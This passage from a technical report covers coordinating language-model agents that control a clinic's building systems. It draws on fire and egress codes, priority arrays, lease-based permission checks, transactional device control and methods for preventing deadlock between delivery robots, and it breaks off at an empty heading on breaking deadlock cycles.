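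The problem is the combination and order of the commands, which separate arrays can't represent, so raising or lowering the ventilation agent's priority would not help. The International Code Council's *Chapter 9 Fire Protection and Life Safety Systems*, part of the model building code that many US states and cities adopt, requires smoke control to activate fans and dampers in a sequence that prevents damage to them and to the ducts. An engineer can meet this requirement with a fixed sequence and a pressure switch that stops the fan. For conflicts between agents, a check before dispatch has to examine the whole joint action.

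### Fire against security

A fire alarm and an intrusion alarm can call for opposite commands at the same door, because people must be able to get out during a fire and the door should keep people out during a break-in. A good lock can often do both. Woestman (2020) explains in *Doors in the means of egress* that doors with electric locks may also have mechanical latches, which keep the door locked from the outside when the power fails. A person inside can still push the bar and leave.

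The rules for releasing the electric part depend on the kind of lock. The main cases in the US model codes are:

| Lock | Normal way out | On a fire alarm | On loss of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door-hardware release | Pushing the bar or handle releases the lock | No specific action required | Unlocks |
| Sensor release | A sensor detects someone approaching from inside | Unlocks | Unlocks |
| Delayed egress | The door opens 15 or 30 seconds after someone tries it | The delay ends immediately | The delay ends immediately |
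| Controlled egress, in some health-care units | Staff release the lock | Unlocks, with some exemptions | Unlocks |

As the first row shows, some electric locks need not open on a fire alarm, contrary to common belief. *Decoded fire protection system requirements for special locking arrangements* (2026), from the door-hardware trade site iDigHardware, confirms that the 2024 codes do not require this of locks that the door's own hardware releases, since anyone inside can already open them. Local rules may be stricter. In Texas, the City of Grand Prairie's *Access control systems* requires all magnetic locks to release on any fire alarm. An engineer therefore has to check the local code for each door before writing the door-access agent's rules.

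The 2021 code text in iDigHardware's *2021 IBC Electromagnetic Locks* (2022) requires a lock that opened on a fire alarm to stay open until someone resets the alarm system, so the door-access agent must not relock it when the smoke reading falls. If the alarm system unlocks exits, the fire alarm standard that iDigHardware (2010) reproduces requires it to do so by the time the public alarm sounds in that area, which leaves no time for a language model to consider whether the alarm is genuine.

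Releasing every door can also be unsafe. Behavioural health units and areas with systems against infant abduction may be exempt from automatic unlocking, according to iDigHardware (2015). Staff need a remote switch that directly cuts power to controlled-egress locks. The clinic's medicine store should stay locked from the outside during a fire or a break-in, but anyone inside must be able to open it. For an ordinary escape door, the engineer should accept that a false alarm may release the lock. A thief might exploit that, but a latch and a guard can limit the loss. Giving an agent a veto over the alarm would be more dangerous because it could trap people in a fire.

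For smoke control, the International Code Council's chapter gives the firefighters' control panel the highest priority of any control point in the building. Other controls can operate a fan or damper only when its three-position switch on the panel is set to "auto". The panel must also be able to override devices that protect equipment, such as the sensor that stops a fan before a coil freezes. The code exempts only required power disconnects from this override. *Firefighter Smoke Control Station*, an equipment manual archived on ManualsLib, also exempts controls that protect people or prevent major damage. The engineer needs to settle this difference with the fire authority before installation.

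Once the first alarm has started an automatic smoke-control response, later alarms should only appear on the panel, according to ManualsLib's *System Design Parameters*. Smoke often spreads to a second zone, and a new set of fan and damper commands could undo the response already in progress. A priority array would not provide this rule, since within a single BACnet slot the latest command always replaces the earlier one.

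Lifts have their own emergency procedure, which in North America comes mainly from the ASME A17.1 safety code. Smoke detectors in the lift lobbies, shaft or machine room trigger a recall. The cars stop answering calls, travel to a designated floor, and open their doors. If the smoke is on that floor, they go to an alternate one. Firefighters can then operate a car with a key. The clinic's fleet agent can't refuse a recall, even if a robot is in the car with urgent medicine. It then has to update its records because the robot may be on a different floor.

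These functions stay on separate, certified equipment partly because of how inspectors approve them. The code requires tests of each smoke-control device and sequence, including the override from the firefighters' panel and operation on standby power. The building can't open until the fire official accepts the system. If an agent were part of that system, every new version of its model could make the test results out of date. They also stay separate because a fire can destroy shared equipment. For smokeproof stairways, the code requires ventilation independent of the building's other systems, with control wiring that can withstand a fire.

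The separation is not always complete. In a proposal record from the Washington State Building Code Council (2024), a fire code committee noted that smoke-control wiring is sometimes part of the building management system, called the lack of protection for such wiring "a big hole in the code", and voted 13 to 0 to close it. But fire-resistant cable does not stop a bad command. A BACnet device takes a command's priority from the message itself, so a program with unrestricted write access could send its own command at slot 2. Agents should receive the alarm status through a one-way connection and have no write access to life-safety slots or equipment.

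### Conflicts that fixed priorities leave open

Fixed priorities work well when one purpose should always win, as smoke control should over energy saving, but badly when either purpose could reasonably come first. If the ventilation agent always outranks the energy agent, it can take the clinic's last 50 kW for a small gain in comfort while the hot water runs cold. The main alternatives are a central arbiter, a staged cascade and negotiation.

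A central arbiter is a single program that receives all requests and sets the final value. A simple version, called trim and respond, already controls duct air pressure in ordinary buildings. Each zone that needs more air sends a request. If the program receives more than a few requests, it raises the pressure setpoint. Otherwise it lowers the setpoint, always staying within fixed limits. Casillas and colleagues report that this method cut fan energy in a Toronto office building by 15 to 30%, depending on the season.

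The arbiter always gives a definite answer, and engineers can read its rules. It can also be designed to command a fan and its dampers together. However, every agent depends on the same program and on honest, accurate requests. A zone with a faulty sensor may request air all day and keep the fan speed high for everyone. The Toronto system filters out these "rogue" zones, but a filter that mistakes a crowded waiting room for a rogue zone could cause starvation, leaving the room short of air indefinitely. The site also needs conventional control sequences to fall back on if the arbiter fails.

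### The S5-SHB cascade

The staged design comes from Rangila, Siriweera and colleagues (2026), in *S5-SHB Agent*, a preprint from March that describes a smart home with ten agents. Seven are language models with separate responsibilities, such as safety, health, security, energy and climate. Every 20 seconds they read the same sensor data and propose commands. If two agents send different commands to one device, the system works through up to four stages:

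1. If one command comes from the safety agent, that command wins.
2. Otherwise, a language model chooses between the commands, using the sensor data, the residents' preferences and the agents' priorities.
3. If the language model fails to decide, the agent with the higher score wins.
4. As a last resort, the agent with the higher fixed priority wins.

The score in the third stage is

*S = 0.6 × a × (1 − 0.5 × c) + 0.4 × p*

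where *a* is the share of the agent's past commands that the system accepted, *c* is its past rate of conflict, and *p* is its priority. Suppose the security agent, with a priority of 0.8, has an acceptance rate of 0.9 and a conflict rate of 0.5. Its score is 0.725. An energy agent with a priority of 0.6, perfect acceptance and no past conflicts scores 0.84 and wins. The formula penalises conflict without asking who was right, so a security agent that often has to block unsafe commands could lose influence for doing its job.

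Rangila and colleagues tested the system in a simulated home with 16 devices and four rooms. When they injected seven faults, including smoke, a gas leak and an intrusion, the number of decisions made by the safety agent rose from 27 to 50. In ten further sessions, the system accepted all 3,916 agent decisions. They report that the cascade resolved every conflict and always preserved the safety agent's decisions.

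These figures provide little evidence that the cascade chooses well. The design guarantees both results, because the last stage always picks a winner and the first always favours the safety agent. An accepted decision may still be wrong. The study doesn't report how many conflicts each stage settled or compare the choices with an expert's. The tests covered one simulated household, a fixed schedule of faults and models from one provider.

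The safety agent is also a language model, and no later stage can correct its mistakes. Every agent has permission to command every device, and only its prompt keeps it within its role. The cascade, like the priority array, looks for conflicts on one device at a time, so it would miss the conflict between the fan and the closed damper. The best safeguard in the design is a set of simple rules in the device firmware, outside the cascade, that respond to smoke, gas and flooding without waiting for any agent.

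Residents can also adjust some priorities. The study's claim that the safety and arbitration agents always rank above the adjustable ones contradicts its own results, which show that a slider can raise the security agent's priority from 0.8 to 1.0. That equals the safety agent's priority and exceeds the arbitration agent's 0.95. The safety agent would still win in the first stage, but in the last stage the security agent would outrank the health agent (0.9). This could be a serious mistake in a home with a sick resident.

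### Negotiation on a simulated power grid

In *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, an April 2026 study from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues let two language-model agents negotiate over diesel generators and batteries. A cost agent tried to reduce costs, and a resilience agent tried to preserve fuel and battery charge for emergencies. In the hour tested, the cost agent's ideal was to draw 0.6 MW from the generators and about 0.34 MW from the batteries, while the resilience agent's was to leave the generators off and charge the batteries at about 0.34 MW.

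The study compared having two agents bargain directly, send offers to a language-model mediator, or send them to a program that calculated a compromise by formula. Neither agent had to reveal its objective. The program starts with the midpoint of the two proposals. In each later round, it computes a weighted average, where an agent's weight is its original distance from the last compromise divided by its present distance. Agents that move closer therefore gain weight.

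To see why the weights matter, suppose one agent requests that a battery discharge at 100 kW and another requests that it charge at 100 kW, so the first compromise is 0 kW. The first agent then moves to 50 kW of discharge and gets a weight of 2. The second moves only to 80 kW of charging and gets a weight of 1.25. A plain average would now be 15 kW of charging, which favors the agent that moved less. The weighted average is (2 × 50 − 1.25 × 80) / 3.25 = 0, so the first agent loses nothing by moving further.

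Poudel and colleagues ran 20 trials of each method and scored the result for each agent from 0 (worst) to 1 (best):

| Method | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Language-model mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Formula | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of first proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three methods beat the midpoint on average, and direct negotiation gave both agents good scores. But its results varied widely between trials and often favoured one agent. The more structured methods were more consistent and, within individual trials, fairer, but they missed some possible gains.

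In the sample trials that Poudel and colleagues describe, direct negotiation took five rounds and negotiation through the mediator took nine. The formula produced no agreement within the ten-round limit because the resilience agent refused to let the batteries discharge. The program then imposed its last weighted average. This rule prevents endless negotiation (a livelock), but it can impose an outcome that an agent never accepted. The study doesn't report how often this happened.

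The experiment is a useful first test, but its conditions were much simpler than those in a working building. It covered a single hour of operation with two agents and synthetic data, and both agents used the same language model and followed instructions to compromise. The method also suits quantities much better than choices, because two agents can split 50 kW but cannot safely average "locked" and "unlocked". Poudel and colleagues say their framework can handle non-numeric decisions, but they tested only power levels.

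For the clinic, a central arbiter with readable rules is better than negotiation for dividing power between ventilation and hot water. Negotiation might be worth its extra time and unpredictability where a landlord's agent and a tenant's agent do not share their objectives with each other, if hard limits and a deadline apply. In both cases, the agents' own write access should be removed. The resulting command should enter each device's priority array through a single slot ranked below the manual operator's, so that technicians and the fire system can still overrule it.

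## Carrying out one task across several devices

A priority array settles which command one device obeys, but many tasks need several devices to change together. Suppose the clinic adds a small operating room. To prepare it, one agent closes the door, runs the supply fan at high speed so that clean air flows outwards, and switches on a "ready" sign. A scheduled cleaning task, run by another agent, opens the door for a robot, slows the fan and switches the sign off. One evening an emergency patient arrives just as the cleaning is due, and the commands reach the devices in this order:

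| Step | Task | Command | Door | Fan | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prepare | Close the door | Closed | Low | Off |
| 2 | Prepare | Speed up the fan | Closed | High | Off |
| 3 | Clean | Open the door | Open | High | Off |
| 4 | Clean | Slow the fan | Open | Low | Off |
| 5 | Clean | Switch the sign off | Open | Low | Off |
| 6 | Prepare | Switch the sign on | Open | Low | On |

All six commands succeeded, but they left the room in a state that neither task was meant to produce. The sign outside now shows "ready" while the door is open and the fan is slow. If the preparation had run before the cleaning, the sign would be off. If the cleaning had run first, the door would be closed and the fan fast.

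This sequence lacks serial equivalence because no order of running the tasks one at a time would have left the same end state. A task can also fail without interference from other tasks. If the fan doesn't start but the sign still comes on, the task lacks atomicity, the property that either all its steps take effect or none do.

Both ideas come from databases, and neither is enough to make a building safe. Serial equivalence allows any order, so cleaning the room last would be valid even with the patient at the door. Atomicity covers a task only until it finishes. In *New Consistency Orchestrators for Emerging Distributed Systems*, Ahsan (2020) describes a routine that turns on an exhaust fan and then a stove. If the fan fails while the stove is on, some other mechanism has to turn off the stove.

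### Four degrees of strictness

In *Home, SafeHome* (2020), Ahsan, Yang and colleagues demonstrated the interleaving problem with real smart plugs. One routine switched a group of devices on, and another, started slightly later, switched the same group off. Some runs ended with a mixture of the two. The team then built SafeHome, a program for a home's central hub that offers several "visibility models", so called because people can see, hear or feel each step as it happens:

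| Model | Tasks that may overlap | End state | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (usual today) | Any | May match no one-at-a-time order | Lasting inconsistent states |
| Eventual | Any that fit a consistent order, even on shared devices | Matches some order | Temporary inconsistent states |
| Partitioned strict | Only tasks with no device in common | Matches some order | Tasks that share a device wait |
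| Global strict | None | Matches some order | Every task waits |

Suppose two people each ask for coffee and then pancakes. Under eventual visibility, the second coffee can brew while the first pancakes cook. Under both strict models, the second person would have to wait until the first breakfast was finished.

The two middle models treat tasks as conflicting only when they use the same device, so either would let the clinic's hot-water heater and cooling plant start together and overload the power supply. Ahsan and colleagues recommend global strict visibility for a home with this problem. A separate limit on total power would be better for a clinic, because global strict visibility would make a medicine delivery wait for the hot-water task to finish.

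### Borrowing a lock

SafeHome keeps a lock for each device in the hub's software. Before a task starts, it must obtain the locks for all its devices. If one is unavailable, the task releases the others and tries again, which prevents tasks from waiting in a circle for each other's locks.

Holding every lock until the end would waste time, so a task can lend out a lock that it isn't using. The borrower comes before the lender in the serial order if the lender hasn't used the device yet, and after it if the lender has finished with the device. SafeHome keeps a planned order of tasks for every device and rejects any loan that would make two of these orders conflict. This rule would have prevented the operating-room fault, because the preparation used the door and fan before the cleaning did but used the sign after it.

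To prevent starvation, SafeHome takes back a borrowed lock after 1.1 times the estimated time needed. If the borrower hasn't finished with the device by then, SafeHome aborts the borrower's task. These locks apply only to tasks that go through the hub, so a person at a wall switch or a vendor's agent with its own write access can still operate a locked device.

### What consistency costs

Ahsan and colleagues measured delays with emulated devices, using workloads based partly on records from three homes. In the morning workload, four people started 29 routines on 31 devices within 25 minutes. Eventual visibility was about as fast as weak visibility, and its median delay was one-sixteenth of that under global strict visibility. In a simulated factory with 50 workers, the median delay was 23.1% longer under eventual visibility than under weak visibility. Eventual visibility always produced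 a final state that could have resulted from running the routines one at a time in some order, while weak visibility sometimes did not. Without lock lending, delays under eventual visibility were 3 to 5.5 times as long.

These results support eventual visibility when temporary states do no harm. A coffee machine can safely run out of turn for a minute, but losing low pressure in an isolation room for a minute is unsafe even if the final state is correct.

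Karanika, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RASC* that SafeHome ensures serial equivalence only if each action takes a fixed time. They measured about 3 seconds for a door to close, about 30 seconds for a window shade to rise and about 7 minutes for a thermostat to warm a room by one degree Fahrenheit. Their software tracks when a device receives a command, starts acting on it and finishes, and it reschedules the remaining actions if one runs late. In tests with recorded action times, it finished routines at least 11% faster than the alternatives, but these didn't include SafeHome's timeline scheduler, the fastest of the three schedulers in Ahsan and colleagues' own tests.

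### When a device fails partway through

SafeHome also places device failures in the serial order. Suppose the operating room's fan reaches high speed and then breaks down before the sign comes on. Under eventual visibility, SafeHome can treat the breakdown as if it happened after the task, so it still switches on the sign and finishes the task. Partitioned strict visibility checks the fan again at the end of the task and aborts if the fan is still down. Global strict visibility aborts if any of the task's devices fails before the task ends.

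Ahsan and colleagues illustrate the lenient rule with a window that closes and then fails. It makes sense to finish the task because the window stays closed, but a fan that fails stops moving air. The engineer therefore has to check whether each device keeps its state when it fails. In the operating room, the agent should switch on the sign only after a fresh reading of airflow or pressure.

In tests where a quarter of the devices failed, eventual visibility aborted more tasks than the stricter models did, but it reversed a smaller share of the commands in those tasks. Users can mark some commands as optional, so a task that locks a door and turns off the lights can finish even if a light doesn't respond.

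### When the record and the device disagree

SafeHome can work out a device's state from its record of commands, without querying the device. This is fast, but the record may be wrong. *Transactuations* (Sengupta, Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues, 2019) describes a burglar-alarm app that sends a command to the siren and then sets an "alarm active" flag. If radio interference blocks the command, the siren stays silent but the app still sets the flag. When the app next detects the intruder, it finds the flag set and doesn't resend the command.

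The team analysed the code of 182 smart-home apps and found that 99 could have unintended effects when a device or message failed. This count doesn't show how often these weaknesses cause trouble in homes. Still, the clinic's agents could easily have the same weakness, because one line of code that updates the record without waiting for the device is enough to cause it.

Sengupta and colleagues' remedy, the transactuation, groups sensor readings, device commands and changes to the record. It runs in three stages:

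1. The software checks that enough sensor readings are recent, for example from the last five seconds.
2. It works out the commands and makes provisional changes to the record, but no device moves yet.
3. It sends the commands and waits for confirmations. If enough arrive, the changes to the record become final. Otherwise the software restores the old record and runs a failure procedure, such as alerting a person.

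The programmer decides how many devices must confirm before a task counts as done. A home should count as locked only if every door confirms, but an alarm can count as ringing if any siren confirms.

SafeHome tries to reverse the commands of a failed task, while a transactuation corrects the record and leaves the devices as they are. With a transactuation, if the operating room's door closes but its fan doesn't start, the door stays closed, the record still shows "not ready", and the staff get an alert. Leaving devices as they are is the better default for equipment that could hurt someone when it moves back.

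A missing confirmation doesn't prove that a command failed, because the confirmation itself may have been lost. In that case, the software would restore the old record even though the device had moved. Sengupta and colleagues recommend choosing values that are safe when wrong. It is better to record a prepared operating room as "not ready" than to record an unprepared one as "ready". In their tests of ten apps with simulated devices, the extra checks made execution take 1.5 times as long on average, partly because of delays in the cloud service. That is acceptable for preparing a room, but an emergency stop must not wait for these checks.

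### Acts that cannot be undone

A database can discard an unfinished change before anyone sees it, but a device's actions affect a building's occupants immediately. If SafeHome aborts a task that has been running the garden sprinklers, it can turn them off, but the lawn will already be wet.

A compensating action is a new action that repairs some of the effects of an earlier one. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a task by a language-model agent so that, if it fails, the system reverses or compensates for its effects until no invalid ones remain. In a building that is often impossible:

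| Earlier act | Compensating action | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|
| Overheating a room | Cool it | Wasted energy and lost time |
| Unlocking an outside door | Lock it again | An intruder who has already entered |
| Opening the isolation room | Close the door and increase extraction | Exposure of people in the corridor |
| Sending medicine to the wrong ward | Send the robot to collect it | A dose that someone has already given |

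Reversing a command can also cause new damage. Karanika and colleagues describe a routine that opens a garage door, sends out a robotic rubbish bin and closes the door. If the bin gets stuck in the doorway, closing the door would hit it. Their fallback moves the bin back inside before closing the door. If the bin can't move at all, the door has to stay open until someone helps, even though this increases the risk of theft.

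*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that if other agents have already acted on a failed task, compensation may also have to be coordinated with their actions. For example, if the fleet agent has already sent a robot through a door, the door-access agent can't cancel the visit just by relocking the door.

A compensating action needs the same checks as any other command. *Agent libOS* (2026), a proposed operating layer for language-model agents, requires separate authorisation for such actions. Engineers should also write these actions in advance. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system for relying on a language model to find them, because the model may invent one that doesn't work.

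Holding commands back until the whole plan has passed its checks reduces the need for repairs. *Cordon* (2026) does this for the outside effects of software agents, which it no longer treats as recoverable once they are released. In a building, a fan may fail to start even after the plan passes its checks, so engineers should also put the steps that are hardest to reverse last. Buyers shouldn't assume that a language-model agent can undo its actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

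### Leases in HearthNet

Some unwanted actions start with a command that was correct when an agent planned it but is out of date when it reaches the device. *HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses leases to stop such commands in a smart home run by four language-model agents. A root agent takes requests and issues the leases. Two managers propose commands, one for devices connected to the home hub and one for devices that only a phone app can control. The fourth agent, the librarian, records events in Git, which keeps every version of a set of files, but can't issue commands.

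Each request goes through four stages:

1. The agents load the device states, the access policy and the identifier of the latest version of the record.
2. The root agent divides the request into tasks, and the managers propose commands.
3. The root agent checks each command against the record, the policy and the user's current wishes. If it approves, it issues a short lease.
4. The manager sends the command to an adapter, a small conventional program that controls the device. The librarian records the result.

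The lease names the manager, the device, the permitted operation and range of values, the versions of the record and policy, the expiry time and a reason. The adapter rejects any command whose lease is missing, expired, outside its limits or tied to an outdated record. In the clinic, a lease might let the ventilation agent set a damper between 20% and 60%, based on version 412 of the record. If smoke control closed the damper first and the record moved to version 413, the adapter would reject the agent's command.

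The same check protects the home when an agent crashes. A restarted manager loads the current record, and if it repeats a command from before the crash, the command fails because the old lease no longer matches. The root agent sorts the crashed manager's tasks into confirmed, in progress and blocked. It gives a task in progress to another manager only if that manager can do the work and the root agent can issue a new lease. Otherwise, it retries later or asks a person.

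Repeating a task that was interrupted by a crash can be dangerous, because the device may already have acted. Setting a lamp to 40% twice does no harm, but dispensing a dose of medicine twice could. *Agent libOS* describes earlier systems that give each request a permanent identity and record the completed ones, so that a repeated request doesn't run again. A medicine dispenser needs this protection as well as a lease.

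Zhan and colleagues tested HearthNet on real devices:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests to set up the home for a day's work, completed | 4 of 5 |
| Median delay for those requests | 8 seconds |
| Conflicts detected and resolved | 5 of 5 |
| Outdated commands rejected | 5 of 5 |
| Expired or invalid leases rejected | 5 of 5 |
| Valid commands rejected by mistake | 0 |

The one failure occurred because the phone agent misidentified an app icon. The lease could not have prevented this, since it only determines whether an agent has permission to act. Checking a lease took less than 0.01 milliseconds, and nearly all of the delay came from the language models.

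Five successes in five trials are weak evidence on their own, since a method that failed 45% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all five. The rejections are still fairly convincing, because they depend on simple comparisons of versions, limits and times that an engineer can test thousands of times. Resolving a conflict, however, depends on a language model's judgement, and the demonstration covered only one kind of conflict, in which a scheduled dimming of the lights clashed with a user's recent request.

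The trial used a single testbed with four agents and about ten devices, including lights, speakers, a camera and a television. Zhan and colleagues assumed that agents might crash but would not be hostile. Because each lease covers only one command, it doesn't make a whole task atomic. For example, the lights may already have changed when the phone agent fails to turn off the television.

In a busy building, the clinic's record might change every second, while a request takes eight seconds. If every change made a lease outdated, agents would keep requesting new leases and never act, which is a livelock. To prevent this, the check should count only changes that affect the proposed command, and the interaction graph can help engineers identify those changes. Zhan and colleagues refer to changes in the "relevant state" but don't explain how the software decides what is relevant.

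### How long a lease should last

In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed the method for computers that keep local copies of shared files. If a computer with a lease crashes, others wait only until the lease expires. A shorter lease reduces this wait but must be renewed more often. For the files they studied, a 10-second lease kept the server's load within 5% of the load with leases that never expired.

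An expired lease on a file does no physical harm, since the computer just has to ask again before using its copy. A door may still be moving when its lease expires, so an actuator's lease has a minimum length:

*lease ≥ message delay + clock error + slowest normal movement + time to confirm*

When setting the length of a lease, a device's slowest normal movement matters more than its average. In 100 trials by Sengupta and colleagues, a door lock took 3.6 seconds on average and 9.8 seconds at most. Adding one second to that maximum for messages and clock error, and another for confirmation, gives a lease of about 12 seconds. Software that used the average plus SafeHome's 10% margin would revoke permission after about 4 seconds and abort tasks whose locks were slow but working. For actions that last minutes, such as warming a room, a short lease with regular renewals is safer than a long one.

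Clock errors can leave two agents holding a lease, or time-limited permission, for the same device. Gray and Cheriton found that this happens when the issuer's clock runs fast or the holder's clock runs slow. Sending the lease's duration instead of its expiry time avoids the need to synchronise the clocks, as long as their drift stays within a known limit.

Even a well-chosen lease will sometimes expire halfway through a movement. HearthNet's published design gives no lease length and no rule for this case. An adapter that checks the lease only when the command arrives will let the motor continue. Cutting the power at expiry could be worse, because it might stop a lift between floors with a robot inside. The right response depends on the equipment:

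- A lift or damper should finish its movement, unless a safety device stops it, and remain reserved until a sensor confirms its position.
- A battery charger or water heater should switch off, so that other equipment can use the power.
- A door held open for a robot should close only when sensors show that the doorway is clear, whatever has happened to the lease.

In all three cases, the agent cannot send new commands after the lease expires. The adapter should also recheck the lease when a movement starts. Karanika and colleagues note that some devices queue commands while they are busy. Without the second check, a command that arrived with a valid lease could start a motor long after the lease expired.

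## Preventing and breaking deadlock

Locks and leases make agents wait, and agents can end up waiting for each other, like the two robots stuck at the clinic's goods lift. Robot A is in the lift, and robot B is in the third-floor lobby in front of it. The lobby holds only one robot.

Engineers draw this situation as a wait-for graph, in which an arrow points from each waiting agent to the agent it is waiting for. One arrow runs from A to B because B occupies the lobby that A needs, and another runs from B to A because A occupies the lift that B needs. The two arrows form a cycle.

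### The four Coffman conditions

In 1971, the computer scientist Edward Coffman and his colleagues described four conditions that must hold together for a deadlock of this kind:

| Condition | In the clinic | Remedy that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion: only one agent at a time can use a resource | The lift and the lobby each hold one robot | Sharing, such as a lobby with room for two |
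| Hold and wait: an agent keeps what it has while it waits for more | A stays in the lift while it waits for the lobby | Reserving everything at once |
| No preemption: nobody can take a resource from its holder | Software can't remove a robot from the lift | Expiry or eviction |
| Circular wait: each agent waits for something the next one holds | A waits for B, and B waits for A | A fixed order of reservation |

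Removing any one condition prevents the deadlock. If a resource has several units, a cycle shows only that deadlock is possible. Suppose the lobby had two spaces and a third robot, C, were in one of them, about to leave for the ward. A and B would still be waiting for each other, but A could get out of the lift as soon as C left.

### Reserving in a fixed order

The best remedy for the lift is usually a fixed order of reservation, in which every robot must reserve the lobby before the lift. While A is still on the ground floor, it reserves the third-floor lobby and then the lift. B requests the lobby, doesn't get it, and waits in the corridor without reserving the lift. A rides up, crosses the lobby and releases both, and B can then reserve them in the same order.

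The method works for any number of resources. The engineer numbers them all, and an agent may request only a resource with a higher number than any it already holds. If agents were waiting on each other in a cycle, the numbers of the resources they were waiting for would have to rise from each agent to the next and still return to the first number, which is impossible.

All agents must reserve in the same order, even where it doesn't match their route. A full trip also uses the ground-floor lobby. If each robot reserves its starting lobby first, A can hold the ground-floor lobby and wait for the third-floor lobby while B does the reverse, and they are deadlocked again. If the ground-floor lobby is number 1, the third-floor lobby is number 2 and the lift is number 3, B has to reserve the ground-floor lobby before it enters the lobby on its own floor. This wastes some time, because the ground-floor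 lobby stays empty until B arrives.

The numbering must include every space that a waiting robot could block. If B waits in the corridor where A has to pass, the robots still deadlock, with A stuck in the lobby instead of in the lift. The engineer can include the corridor in the numbering or mark a waiting bay beside the route.

### Other ways to remove a condition

A robot can also reserve the lift, both lobbies and the corridor in a single request, which the reservation software grants or refuses as a whole. The robot then never holds part of its route while waiting for the rest. SafeHome, the smart-home hub described earlier, obtains its locks in the same way. A robot still has to stand somewhere while it waits, so this remedy needs waiting bays too.

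An agent can reserve everything at once only if it knows in advance what it will need. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that share files and servers, points out that language-model agents often can't know this, because their plans emerge as they work. If the clinic's fleet agent decides halfway through a delivery to stop at the second floor, it must either release its reservations and start again or ask for more while keeping what it has. The second option brings back hold and wait.

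Expiry and eviction suit resources that software can take back. The energy agent can withdraw 30 kW from the hot-water heater within a second, and the water cools only a little. They don't suit the lift, because a robot can still be in the car after its lease expires.

Sharing may need building work. With two spaces in the lobby, A can leave the lift while B is still waiting, which is enough for a clinic with two robots. If the clinic buys a third, two robots can fill the lobby while the third waits in the lift, and the deadlock returns. The reservation software can prevent this without a bigger lobby by allowing at most two robots in the lobby and lift combined.

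### The banker's algorithm

Prevention rules apply to every request, even when there is no danger, while avoidance methods check each request and refuse only those that could lead to deadlock. The best-known avoidance method is the banker's algorithm, which Edsger Dijkstra devised in the 1960s. It treats resources like a banker's cash, which the banker lends only if there is still some order in which every customer could borrow up to an agreed limit and then repay.

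Suppose the clinic sets aside 100 kW for three jobs that draw more power as they go through their stages. A job that is waiting for its next stage keeps drawing what it already has, and staff can't interrupt it without spoiling the load. At the moment, 30 kW is free:

| Job | Holds | Declared maximum | May still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steriliser | 30 kW | 70 kW | 40 kW |
| Instrument washer | 30 kW | 50 kW | 20 kW |
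| Drying cabinet | 10 kW | 50 kW | 40 kW |

The algorithm first checks whether all the jobs can finish in some order. The washer may need another 20 kW, which is available. When it finishes, it returns its whole 50 kW, leaving 60 kW free. The steriliser can then take its 40 kW and finish, which leaves 90 kW free, more than enough for the drying cabinet. This state is called safe because at least one order works even if every job needs its maximum.

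The drying cabinet now requests 20 kW. A simple limit on total power would allow this, because enough is free. But the cabinet would then hold 30 kW, leaving only 10 kW free. The washer and the cabinet might each need another 20 kW and the steriliser another 40 kW, so no job could be sure of finishing. The algorithm therefore makes the cabinet wait. If the washer requests the same 20 kW, the algorithm grants it at once, because the washer can then finish.

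An unsafe state isn't necessarily a deadlock, since the cabinet might finish without using its maximum. The algorithm therefore sometimes delays a job unnecessarily, but it rules out deadlock if the declared maximums are correct. If the washer could actually draw 70 kW, it might need another 40 kW, as might each of the other jobs. With only 30 kW free, the state the algorithm approved at the start would already have been unsafe.

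This is why the method suits equipment with a rating plate better than language-model agents, which may change their plans. An engineer can enforce a cap outside the agent and use it as the declared maximum, but the method is useless if the cap is too high. If each job could claim all 100 kW, the algorithm would let only one job hold any power at a time. The algorithm also assumes that jobs eventually finish and that the supply stays constant. If a fault cut the supply to 80 kW, the safe state in the table would become unsafe without any new request.

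The same test works for the lift. A is in the lift and has declared that it will need the lobby. B asks for the lobby and has declared that it will need the lift. If B got the lobby, neither robot could finish, so the algorithm keeps B outside until A has passed.

### Finding a deadlock that has already happened

If prevention is incomplete, software can look for cycles in the wait-for graph while the agents run. *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for characters in video games. A language model writes a list of actions for each character, all in a single call. The lists can include waits for another character to reach a milestone or for something in the game world to meet a condition. Ordinary code then runs the lists and searches the graph for cycles in every frame. When it finds one, the model writes a new plan.

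In this design, only waits for other characters produce arrows, which would be dangerous in the clinic. If the software recorded B as waiting for "lift empty", a condition of the building, the graph would contain the arrow from A to B but not the arrow from B to A, so it would not show the deadlock. The engineer has to record each wait for a device or a space as a wait for whoever occupies it.

In a two-player cooking game with unexpected events added, SyncPlan (You et al.) completed 93.0% of tasks on one map, compared with 71.5% for the best rival language-model system. This result doesn't show how much the deadlock detector helped, because SyncPlan also used a model trained on the game and software that identified outdated plans, and You et al. reported no test that removed only the detector.

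A central graph requires one program to know who is waiting for whom. If robots A and B come from different vendors, neither vendor may share its records. Probe messages can find the cycle without a shared graph:

1. When A has been blocked for a while, its software sends a probe marked "started by A" to the software of the robot it is waiting for, B.
2. If B is moving normally, its software discards the probe. If B is blocked too, its software forwards the probe to whichever agent B is waiting for.
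3. If the probe comes back to A, there is a cycle.

Each vendor needs to know only whom its own robots are waiting for, but all the vendors have to support the protocol. If a person leaves a trolley in the lobby, the protocol won't detect the blockage, because the person won't forward a probe and no cycle will appear in any graph. The clinic therefore also needs the stall alarms that a later section describes. The simple version of the protocol also assumes that an agent needs everything it is waiting for. If A could use either of two lobbies, a returning probe would show only that one of the two was blocked.

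Late messages can produce phantom deadlocks. Suppose B backs out of the lobby but is still waiting for the lift, and the message releasing the lobby is delayed. The detector still has an arrow from A to B, although A could now leave the lift. A real deadlock doesn't go away on its own, so the detector can check again after a few seconds and compare the result with a lobby sensor's reading before it orders any robot to move.

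### Breaking the cycle

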